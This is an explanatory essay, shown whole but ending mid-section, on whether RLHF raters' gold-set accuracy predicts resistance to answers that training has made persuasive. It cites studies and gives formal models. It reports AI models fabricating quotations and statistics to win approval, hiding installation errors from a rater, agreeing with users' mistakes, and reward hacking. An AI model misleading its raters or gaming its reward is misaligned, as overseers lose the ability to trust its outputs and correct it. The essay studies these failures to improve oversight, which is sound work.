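# Why gold-set accuracy may not predict rater resistance to optimized persuasion

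## Gold items, raters and models trained on their ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. They pay raters to say which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is right, and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters favored. Careless raters spoil the data, so developers check them with gold items, which are questions whose correct judgment is already known, mixed unmarked into the ordinary work. A rater's gold-set accuracy is the share of gold items the rater judges correctly. Developers use it to decide which raters to trust, but it is less clear how well it predicts a rater's judgment of answers from a model that training has made better at winning approval.

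Suppose a rater checks answers to questions about long articles. Her gold set has twenty answers, and half of them contain a planted error, such as a wrong date or an argument that starts out defending one option and ends up defending the other. She misjudges one of the twenty. She then rates an answer from the newly trained model. It picks the wrong option, but it is fluent and cites a named study and some precise dollar figures. She approves this answer, which is unlike any in her gold set.

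The gold set in this example is invented, but a rater gave a similar approval in a real study. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers about long passages before and after RLHF. They hired 45 evaluators, had each judge 10 trial arguments, and kept 35 after dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed blindly with the model. One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, and the model chose the wrong option both before and after training. Before training, it argued loosely that publishers might attract more submissions. Afterwards, it produced what looked like quotations, with named economists and a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated evidence. The rater commented, "Agree! statement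 and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment. After examining the code, they argue that bugs in the training setup gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages it saw in training lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they fixed one version of the setup, which also meant moving to a newer base model, accuracy rose and the misleading behavior disappeared. They did not rerun the human study, so their objection bears on how often ordinary RLHF produces answers like the one about journals, and much less on whether a screened rater will approve such an answer.

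### The rating loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a distribution over the outputs it gives. With the production of outputs at either end, the loop runs like this:

1. The policy produces outputs, typically two for the same prompt.
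2. Raters compare them and mark the one they prefer, or judge a single output right or wrong.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments and gives each output a score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.
5. The changed policy produces new outputs, and developers can send these to raters and go round again.

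For comparisons, the usual reward model has a simple form. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) writes it, the probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂, given prompt x, is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores come out at 50%. If one scores two points higher, the predicted preference for it is about 88%.

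This formula includes the raters' choices but not their reasons. If raters tend to prefer answers with statistics, because in their experience such answers tend to be careful ones, the reward model will score answers with statistics higher, and step 4 will produce more statistics whether or not they are true.

Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human with limited time judges it correct, and what score it gets in training. Training optimizes the policy only for the score. That score imitates human judgment, which is an imperfect guide to correctness, so weaknesses in the raters carry over into the score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says it therefore needs regularization, a restraint on how far training moves the model. Optimization pressure is how far training has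 pushed the policy toward high ratings, and researchers often measure it as the policy's divergence from the starting model.

RLHF is now one of several methods used at this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. When a program can verify the answer, the reward doesn't depend on persuading a rater. But many tasks can't be checked this way, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remains central in safety training, personalization and evaluation.

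### Where gold items enter

Gold items belong to step 2. They test raters on outputs whose status somebody settled beforehand. The developer needs to know whether the ratings of the policy's new outputs are right, but gold items don't test this directly. The developer has to infer that a rater who was right about the items with known answers is probably right about the others.

The practice is older than RLHF and comes from crowdsourcing, where companies give small tasks, such as labeling images, to large numbers of online workers. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a 2018 survey by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, describes gold questions as a common approach and reports that they are considered one of the most objective ways to measure a worker's performance. The crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower had the method built in. The survey also cites a 2011 paper by Oleson and colleagues, who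 argue that gold items are difficult and costly to produce and propose generating them from answers already known to be correct.

Because the answers are known in advance, software can check them automatically and estimate how far to trust each worker. The simplest estimate is accuracy:

1 − (gold items missed ÷ gold items shown),

A developer can then set an accuracy threshold and remove workers who fall below it. If the threshold is 70%, a worker who misses 5 of 20 gold items has 75% accuracy and stays, but missing 7 would lower it to 65% and lead to removal. Gold items can also train workers who are shown the correct answer after a miss. Daniel and colleagues list feedback on submitted work as one way to train workers.

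Pay can also depend on the gold-item score. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract in which a company pays a rater a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater's answers to gold items pass a statistical test. In their model, the company cannot observe how committed the rater is and must estimate it from those answers.

Gold-set accuracy is a cruder measure than it looks, even before any model has optimized against the raters. If 80% of the outputs in a gold set are right and 20% are wrong, a rater who approves everything scores 80%, which passes a 70% threshold. The false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as right, is closer to what matters for a model in training, and this rater's is 100%. Daniel and colleagues cite work that found highly skewed answers to be the biggest threat to gold-based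 checks. Balancing the set fixes this particular problem, as does reporting false approvals and false rejections separately.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that traditional quality checks fit preference data badly, because raters differ and there is no true label for each item. Gold items therefore have to be ones with a clear answer. These are reasonable for catching people who click at random, but raters may be easier to mislead on other items.

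### Attention, skill and resistance

A high gold score could reflect attention, meaning that the rater reads the material instead of clicking through it. It could reflect skill at the task. For example, a skilled rater who checks programs can follow the code and knows which mistakes to look for. Or it could reflect resistance, which here means a low false-approval rate on outputs that training has optimized to win approval. An ordinary gold set is much better suited to measuring attention and skill than resistance.

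The simplest model in Liu and colleagues' paper makes the assumption visible. With probability θ the rater is committed and judges as an ideal rater would. Otherwise the rater tosses a coin. On a gold item with a certain answer, expected accuracy is then

θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2,

so a rater who scores 95% has an estimated θ of 0.9. For monitoring effort, this is a sensible model. But the worst rater it allows is one who guesses, and guessing is wrong half the time in no particular direction. It has no place for a rater who is fully committed and still wrong in a predictable direction because the answer was built to appeal to her. On such answers she does worse than the coin, and an estimate of θ from plain gold items will not show it.

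Some evidence suggests that raters can pay attention and still judge wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues examined datasets in which the same person rated identical or closely similar content more than once. One rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across the data, they report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items. Nobody had optimized the wording against the raters, so this was not persuasion, but it suggests that surface wording can change the judgments of people who would pass a standard check.

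Wen and colleagues tested whether their raters' error rate rose after RLHF because the raters tried less hard on the trained model's outputs. On the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after RLHF. On a programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The programming task also shows how skill can come apart from resistance. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that raters mostly judged a program by running a few simple tests on it, so they built the training reward to match: a program scored if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. After training, wrong programs often passed the tests that raters wrote for themselves, tests the model had never met, and contained fewer of the obvious slips that raters look for first. The raters were applying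 a real skill, one that would have served them well on a gold set of ordinary buggy programs. Training had made that skill less useful. (Here too Chandna and colleagues object to the setup: tight length limits may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.)

### The claim and the opposing view

The claim is that a rater can have high attention and skill, and hence high gold-set accuracy, but low resistance, and that training on ratings pushes the policy toward the outputs where low resistance matters. Because training favors outputs with high scores, wrong answers that raters catch become rarer and wrong answers that they approve become more common. Optimized persuasion refers to the features that spread in this way, whether or not anyone intends it, and that raise approval without making the output more correct. The gold set, meanwhile, still contains only the kinds of error its makers thought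 of when they built it. A separate formal argument explains why accuracy on a fixed set puts no firm limit on errors under this sort of pressure.

Gold items can screen out some raters who have no resistance to persuasion. A balanced gold set will quickly identify someone who approves everything, as Wen and colleagues' trial round was meant to do. The dispute is about whether gold-set accuracy predicts resistance among raters who have passed.

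A serious argument that gold-set accuracy does predict resistance is that carefulness may well be a general trait. A rater who goes back to the article to check a date will probably also check a quotation, and that habit catches both planted errors and fabricated statistics. Liu and colleagues offer some support: in their experiment with 90 raters, those who answered every gold item correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary items than the rest. But no policy had been trained to exploit those raters, so the result doesn't show whether gold-set accuracy also predicts accuracy on responses optimized to exploit them.

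Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems. But those cases involved feedback from users, which they call importantly different from feedback from annotators (raters). Checking and selecting raters could plausibly account for some of the difference, although they do not test that.

Both sides could be partly right, because gold-set accuracy might predict which raters are harder to fool without predicting how often they will be fooled. The more accurate of two raters may usually resist persuasion better, even if optimization raises the false-approval rate for both. A developer choosing whom to hire cares about how raters compare, but one deciding whether the ratings are good enough to train on cares about the false-approval rate itself, which could be much higher than a reassuring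 gold-set average suggests.

The obvious test is to score a group of raters on an ordinary gold set, then measure their false-approval rate on outputs from a policy trained to maximize their approval. No published study appears to have done this. Wen and colleagues come close, but they list as a limitation that they did not study evaluators of varying ability, so their results cannot show whether raters with better screening scores would have been more resistant.

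Developers who doubt that gold-set accuracy predicts resistance to optimized persuasion have three partial remedies. They can add adversarial gold items, whose wrong answers are deliberately convincing. They can rotate gold sets, retiring and replacing items on a schedule or as the policy changes. They can also run red-team probes, in which a person or a model searches for outputs that a given group of raters will wrongly approve.

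## Why accuracy on a fixed set does not limit errors under optimization

A gold-set score is a rater's average accuracy over the items in the set. Training changes which wrong answers the policy gives, so this score may be a poor guide to the rater's accuracy on the trained policy's answers.

Suppose wrong answers come in styles, written s. One style might be the plain mistake, another the mistake stated with great assurance. A rater wrongly approves a wrong answer of style s with probability f(s). Among the wrong answers in the gold set, a share g(s) has style s. Among the wrong answers that the policy gives, the share is p(s). The rater's expected false-approval rate on the gold set is then

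Σ g(s) f(s),

and her rate on the policy's live outputs is

Σ p(s) f(s).

She is the same rater in both sums, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Only the weights differ, and the gap between the two rates is

Σ (p(s) − g(s)) f(s).

Because f(s) lies between 0 and 1, the gap is largest when she approves everything in the styles that the policy uses more than the gold set does, and nothing in the others. This maximum gap is the total variation distance between g and p, which is the sum of p(s) − g(s) over the styles where p is larger. If the policy and the gold set have no styles in common, the distance is 1, and a rater with a perfect gold score could approve every wrong answer the policy gives. If they partly overlap, the problem is confined to the styles that the gold set lacks or underweights. A style with g(s) = 0 adds nothing to the gold sum, so no gold score limits f(s) for that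 style.

More gold items of the same kinds don't help with this. If a rater catches all 100 wrong answers in a gold set, the developer can be 95% confident that her false-approval rate is below about 3%. If she caught all of 10,000 wrong answers, the limit would be about 0.03%. But both limits apply to the mix g, and the developer wants to know about p.

Inferring a rater's error rate under optimization from her gold-set error rate requires a further assumption. The developer could assume that the two mixes of styles are similar, or that f varies little between styles. If f varies little, the weights hardly matter, because the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest values of f. For example, if a rater's false-approval rate is between 2% and 8% in every style, no policy can raise her average by more than six points. This second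 assumption expresses, in the model's terms, the argument that carefulness is a general trait.

### How training changes the mix

A random change in the mix would be as likely to make the rater's job easier as harder. Training on her approval isn't random. In the usual setup, the policy p maximizes expected reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀:

E[r] − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀).

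KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities for the trained policy's outputs. It is zero when they are identical. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, interpret β as optimization pressure, since a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best policy for this objective has a known form,

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

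where y is an output and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes one. For any policy q, the objective can be rewritten as (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p*). The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q = p*, so no other policy does better.

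Now let the reward be the rater's probability of approving an output, and let that depend only on the output's style. Adding up the outputs in each style gives

p(s) ∝ p₀(s) exp(β f(s)).

Training therefore multiplies each style's starting share by an amount that grows exponentially with the rater's weakness to that style. If she approves one style 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, then at β = 10 training increases the ratio of the first style's share to the second's by a factor of about 1,800.

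Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training changes the average of any bounded feature of the outputs by that feature's covariance with exp(βr) under the starting model, divided by Z. If the feature and r are both f, the covariance cannot be negative, because exp(βf) rises with f. So among wrong answers, training on a rater's approval never lowers that rater's false-approval rate, and it raises the rate whenever f differs between styles the starting model already produces.

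This argument assumes that the optimizer reaches the exact optimum and that the reward matches the rater's approval perfectly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true in deployed systems, where developers train reward models on limited comparisons and optimize the policy with limited computing power. A reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons also gives scores on a log-odds scale instead of approval probabilities, which changes how fast each style grows. The argument also holds f fixed, though a real rater might learn from experience or get tired. If the starting model never produces a style, p₀(s) is zero, and the formula keeps that style's probability at zero.

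### A worked example

This example considers only wrong answers for now, as if the policy couldn't answer any of the questions correctly, and divides them into three styles. A plain error has no special persuasive features, and the rater approves 5% of these. An assertive error has a confident tone, and she approves 20%. A tailored error has details that suit the question and seem to settle it, such as an invented quotation from a relevant expert, and she approves 80%. At the start, 90% of the policy's wrong answers are plain, 9.5% are assertive and 0.5% are tailored.

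| β | Plain | Assertive | Tailored | False-approval rate | Divergence from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 2.1% | 8.4% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 69% | 15% | 16% | 19% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 8.7% | 4.1% | 87% | 71% | 4.3 |

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The rater is as good at β = 10 as she was at the start, but she approves 71% of wrong answers instead of 6.8%. The total variation distance between the first and last mixes of wrong answers is 0.87, so her approval rate could have risen by up to 87 points, and it rose by 64.

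In this model, most of the rise in the false-approval rate comes at higher β. The slope of the rate with respect to β equals the variance of f across the current mix. At the start, almost every wrong answer is plain, so the variance is tiny and the rate rises by about half a percentage point per unit of β. By β = 5, it rises by more than seven points per unit. A developer who checked the policy's outputs at β = 2 would find a false-approval rate of 8.4% and might reasonably conclude that little had changed.

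Suppose the developer builds the gold set by drawing 100 wrong answers from the starting model. The chance that none of them is tailored is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs about 600. But a set of 600 will contain only about three tailored answers, and a rater who approves all three loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. To notice this weakness, the developer would need to report results for each style separately, and would therefore have to know already that tailored errors were a style worth looking for.

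The penalty provides one guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most the square root of half the divergence. If the gold set is a fair sample of the starting model's wrong answers, this limits how far the live rate can rise above the gold rate. At β = 2 the limit is about 10 points, and the actual rise is under two. At β = 5 the limit is 47 points, and at β = 10 it is above 100, which makes it useless. A gold score can therefore support a claim about a lightly trained policy, provided that the gold errors came from the model that training started with. The guarantee doesn't cover errors planted by hand, because they are a different mix from the starting model's errors.

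### When the better scorer is easier to fool

The gold score underestimates every rater's error rate. Under the model, it can also rank raters in the wrong order, so a developer who uses it only to choose between them may still pick the worse one.

Rater A is excellent at catching ordinary mistakes but trusts specific details. She approves 2% of plain errors, 10% of assertive ones and 90% of tailored ones. Rater B misses more ordinary mistakes but is more suspicious of specific details, and approves 10%, 15% and 30%. On a gold set with the starting mix, A's false-approval rate is 3.2% and B's is 10.6%, so a developer who keeps only the best scorers will keep A. On the outputs from β = 10 in the table, A approves 79% of the wrong answers and B approves 28%. B already does slightly better at β = 5, approving 14% to A's 17%. If plain and assertive errors keep their starting proportions to each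 other, B approves fewer wrong answers than A once tailored errors exceed about 11% of them.

Those outputs came from a policy trained on the approval of the rater in the first example. The contrast is larger if developers train a separate policy on each rater's approval. At β = 10, A approves 87% of the wrong answers from her policy, while B approves 11% of those from hers, barely changed from 10.6%. B's approval differs so little between styles that her policy gains little by switching. A has one severe weakness, and training shifts her policy toward exploiting it.

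These invented numbers show only that a reversal is possible. Rater A does better than B on every mix only if she is at least as good as B in every style. That could well be common if carefulness is a general trait. How often the order reverses has to be measured.

### When optimization removes the errors

The example so far left out correct answers. Suppose instead that half of the starting outputs are correct and the first rater approves 90% of those. The other half are wrong, in the same three styles and proportions as before.

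At β = 10, wrong answers fall from 50% of all outputs to 0.2%. Wrong answers that the rater approves fall more than twentyfold, from 3.4% of outputs to 0.15%. Training has favored correct answers because she approves them slightly more often than tailored errors, and because they started out 200 times as common. But she approves 71% of the wrong answers that remain, which is ten times her original false-approval rate.

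The 0.15% figure matters for a user who asks one question and acts on the answer, and by that measure training has worked very well. But for a developer who relies on the rater to catch the remaining errors, the relevant figure is 71%.

This result holds only if correct answers are reasonably common at the start. If only 1% of starting outputs are correct, 17% of outputs are still wrong at β = 10. If only 0.1% are correct, 68% are still wrong. The result also depends on how often the rater approves correct answers. Suppose half of the starting outputs are correct but the rater approves only 60% of those, perhaps because they are cautious or hard to follow. Wrong answers then fall from 50% of outputs to 4% at β = 10, but with more pressure they climb back to 21% at β = 20 and 67% at β = 30.

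Shapira and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms. Training makes a bad attribute more common when the average of exp(βr) is higher among outputs with the attribute than among outputs without it. As β grows, each average depends more on the highest-scoring outputs in its group, so a few rare outputs with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change. In the example, tailored errors start as 0.25% of all outputs but eventually cause the share of wrong answers to rise again.

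So the argument against gold scores is strongest where the policy can't produce correct answers, or where correct answers get less approval than some wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues have some evidence on how often the second case occurs. They took factual questions and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score.

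They then checked whether this gap predicted the effect of optimization. They drew N responses to each prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, so a larger N meant more optimization pressure. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the reward favored endorsement and rarer on the others. Reward models did the scoring and every prompt contained a false belief, so the 30–40% figure doesn't estimate how often human raters prefer wrong answers in general. But it suggests that the unfavorable case isn't rare, at least when the truth is unwelcome.

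The other condition is that the policy cannot reach correct answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll objected to something close to this in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, where the policy was seldom given the information it needed to answer.

### Goodhart's law

The style model is an example of Goodhart's law, named for Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens when a measure M stands in for a goal G.

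Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random noise. In the model, the metric M equals the goal G plus a normally distributed error. Selecting for a high M also selects for a positive error, so G is lower on average than M suggests, though still higher than it would have been without selection. For raters, the equivalent is random slips, and a gold set is a reasonable way to estimate how often those occur.

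In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the system to a region where the old relationship between M and G doesn't hold. In one version, a change in regime, G = M + x when M is at or below some boundary a, and G = M + y above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speed in winds stronger than it was designed for. Readings from ordinary days would not expose the fault. The style model is closest to this version because approval tracks correctness fairly well among plain errors and badly among tailored ones, and training moves the policy from plain errors to tailored ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that it is hard to anticipate because the change in behavior is sharp.

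Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A rater who trusts answers that contain statistics could be misled in the same way.

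In the style model, tailored errors spread simply because they score well, even though the policy has no goals and no information about the rater. This differs from adversarial Goodhart, which requires another agent that manipulates the measure to serve its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the adversarial case on the grounds that its models weren't powerful enough for such strategies, and advised caution about extrapolating to models that are. If a policy could work out what a particular rater fails to check, it might reach tailored errors sooner than the formula predicts, or invent styles that were effectively absent at the start.

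The harm from optimizing a measure depends partly on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple case M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the error is normally distributed, the harm is slight. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, huge errors are more common than huge successes. G and M are then negatively correlated among the highest values of M, so higher scores in that range tend to go with worse outcomes.

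*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the divergence penalty doesn't prevent this when the errors are heavy-tailed. The construction takes the outputs with reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is any constant. The average reward then rises by roughly c or more, since each of those outputs has a reward above t. As t increases, the divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero, because outputs with extreme rewards were not very rare to begin with. The resulting policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence, yet no more real value than the starting model.

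If errors are light-tailed, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the outputs grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the error is independent of true value and true value has no upper bound. They also examined the tails of the scores from two actual reward models. When one of them, the 7-billion-parameter model Starling, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the rewards looked approximately normal. They take this as evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

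The extreme case can't occur in the style model, because a probability of approval never exceeds 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. The problem in the style model is that errors depend on the kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters with a small example. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 are scored with normal error of variance 4, and the rest are scored without error. The measure is unbiased at every level of true value and its errors are light-tailed, yet under extreme selection the expected true value goes to zero, the average before selection, because nearly all the highest scores belong to middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains the overoptimization measured in earlier work,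 and they say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

A developer can use a gold set to estimate a rater's average error very precisely and still not know whether the rater's errors are concentrated in one kind of answer.

### Two more general theorems

Skalse and colleagues studied in 2022 whether an imperfect proxy, such as a rater's approval, can be safe to optimize, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change in policy raises the score on one and lowers the score on the other. The first theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, such as the set of all ways of assigning probabilities to outputs. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. So if approval and correctness each distinguish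 between policies in the set but rank them differently, some change in policy raises approval and lowers correctness.

In the counter-case above, the rater approves 90% of correct answers and training nearly eliminates errors, but her approval is still hackable. A policy that gives half correct answers and half plain errors wins 47.5% approval, and one that gives only tailored errors wins 80%. Switching from the first to the second raises approval and reduces correctness from 50% to zero. The theorem guarantees that such a switch exists, but training in the counter-case doesn't make it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected form of a second, more encouraging theorem. On a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This applies to a developer who uses ratings only to choose among ten finished models,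 although nothing guarantees that the raters' approval is one of the unhackable proxies.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that distortion is inevitable. They borrow a model from economics in which workers shift effort away from tasks that their employer doesn't measure. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the system's behavior follows the evaluation rather than the true objective. In the system's choices, a dimension with true importance w counts for (1 − λ)w, plus λ times its weight in the evaluation if the evaluation covers it. They prove that the unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than they should, that the overall division of effort is wrong, and that total quality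 is lower than it could be.

The proof requires diminishing returns to effort as well as a fixed budget. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the evaluation misses at least one dimension entirely. That is plausible for raters, who may never look up a source, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, that the evaluation covers one of them with its correct weight, that λ is one half, and that quality is the square root of effort. The system then puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality instead of 50%, but total quality falls by only about 5%. The limited-effort model also fits some failures better than others. It fits a policy that neglects to check a claim, because skipping the check saves effort. It fits less well when the policy invents a convincing quotation, since that is extra work done to win approval.

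### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater's errors can also come from missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF produces when the rater sees only part of what the system did.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can install a graphics toolkit called CUDA in the ordinary way, in which case any error message appears in the log. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages, or skip the installation. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, a clean log looks better to her than a log with an error, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. They calculated how suspicious she would have to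 be for the agent to stop hiding errors. In their simulations, the agent's behavior changed exactly where the calculation predicted.

The general argument goes as follows. The rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and she judges by the value she expects under that belief. Call this the apparent value. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the apparent value and not the true one. Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counting only the cases where it does, and its underestimation error as the same thing in reverse. For any policy, then,

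apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error.

When no policy is both truly best and best-looking, moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value. Apparent value minus true value therefore goes up, so either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its good work more visible. In another of their examples, the agent produces a long log that the rater would prefer not to read, because without it she might not believe that the agent had done the job.

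The style model fits into this framework if f(s) is the rater's confidence that an answer of style s is correct, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. When every answer is wrong, the overestimation error equals the false-approval rate. If the rater gives correct answers a 60% chance of being right and tailored errors an 80% chance, the policy that looks best to her produces only tailored errors. Its overestimation error is 0.8, compared with zero for a policy that is always correct, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

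Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply where correct answers win 90% approval, because the policy that looks best is also truly best. It also doesn't apply to the first worked example. If no policy can answer correctly, all policies are equally good by this standard, including one that misleads the rater. The rise from 6.8% to 71% comes from the formula for the trained policy, not from the theorem. The two results cover different situations, so a developer has to know which one the task resembles.

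The theorem assumes that what the rater sees follows deterministically from what happened, and that she chooses between options with probabilities that depend on their apparent values through the logistic function, as in the usual reward model. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't really choose like this, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't require her to reason well, since her belief about what happened can be any probability distribution. Lang and colleagues study only missing observations, but a rater who has all the evidence and runs out of time, as raters of long passages may, could be misled in much the same way.

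Telling the learning algorithm what the rater can and can't see solves the problem only in some cases. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small test cases, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they specified exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no algorithm could have learned from the rater's judgments which was better.

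The gap between apparent and true value closes on average when the rater knows the exact policy that produced the outputs and reasons perfectly about it, even if she sees very little. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that a rater who relies on experience with an old gold set is missing information about the current policy. In the worked example, 87% of wrong answers at β = 10 contain details chosen to suit the question, compared with one in 200 in the starting mix. A rater who knew this could treat such details as a reason for suspicion, but experience with the starting mix alone gives her little reason to.

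## What passing gold items has been shown to predict

A rater's gold score doesn't limit how many errors they can make on unfamiliar kinds of answer, but it may help predict those errors. Raters who pass gold items also do better on the rest of their work, which is some evidence that it does. But in the studies so far, either that work was mostly about as clear-cut as the gold items, or the researchers compared whole groups instead of individual raters.

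### Raters who pass and raters who fail

The most direct evidence on preference data is an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They recruited 90 people through the online research platform Prolific and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Most of the prompts asked for help with something harmful or illegal, such as smuggling weapons through customs. Two of the nine pairs were gold items. For 45 of the raters, these looked like the other pairs, but for the rest, the same two prompts also contained a sentence telling the rater which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. All 90 received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold items right.

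| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed both | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Raters who passed did better work with both kinds of check. Liu and colleagues conclude from the wider gap, 11 points, that ordinary-looking items are better at identifying good raters, but there is weaker evidence for this. Each rater's accuracy comes from only seven items, so an 11-point gap is less than one item per rater. The two gaps differ by four points, and the standard error of that difference would be about five points if each group of 45 had split evenly into passes and failures.

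The ordinary items were also fairly easy. Liu and colleagues used only pairs for which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 90%, to be confident of the right answer. For the gold items, the probability was above 99.99%. The experiment therefore shows that raters who get extremely clear items right are also better at clear ones. Accuracy on gold items probably predicts accuracy on harder items to some extent, but the experiment didn't include any harder items.

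Two gold items are also a weak filter. A rater who gets 81.1% of all items right, the average among those who failed the ordinary-looking check, would still get both gold items right about 66% of the time.

Gold items can improve raters' work as well as measure it. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph. They tried five standard ways of raising quality, including bonuses, paying per face and splitting up the task. The only one that worked was visible gold, which shows workers their accuracy on gold items during the task. The best version, which also attached consequences to the results, raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold.

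In the same study, accuracy fell consistently as the number of faces in a photograph rose, so a gold set of uncrowded photographs would have overstated people's accuracy on crowded ones. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the choice of training examples biased workers. A rater who learns from gold items with obvious errors might get better only at finding obvious errors.

### A rater who chooses how hard to work

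The theory behind the Prolific experiment concerns the contract that Liu and colleagues study, in which a rater earns a bonus if her answers to n gold items suggest a high enough commitment level θ. She prefers to exert less effort, so she chooses the θ that best balances expected pay against effort.

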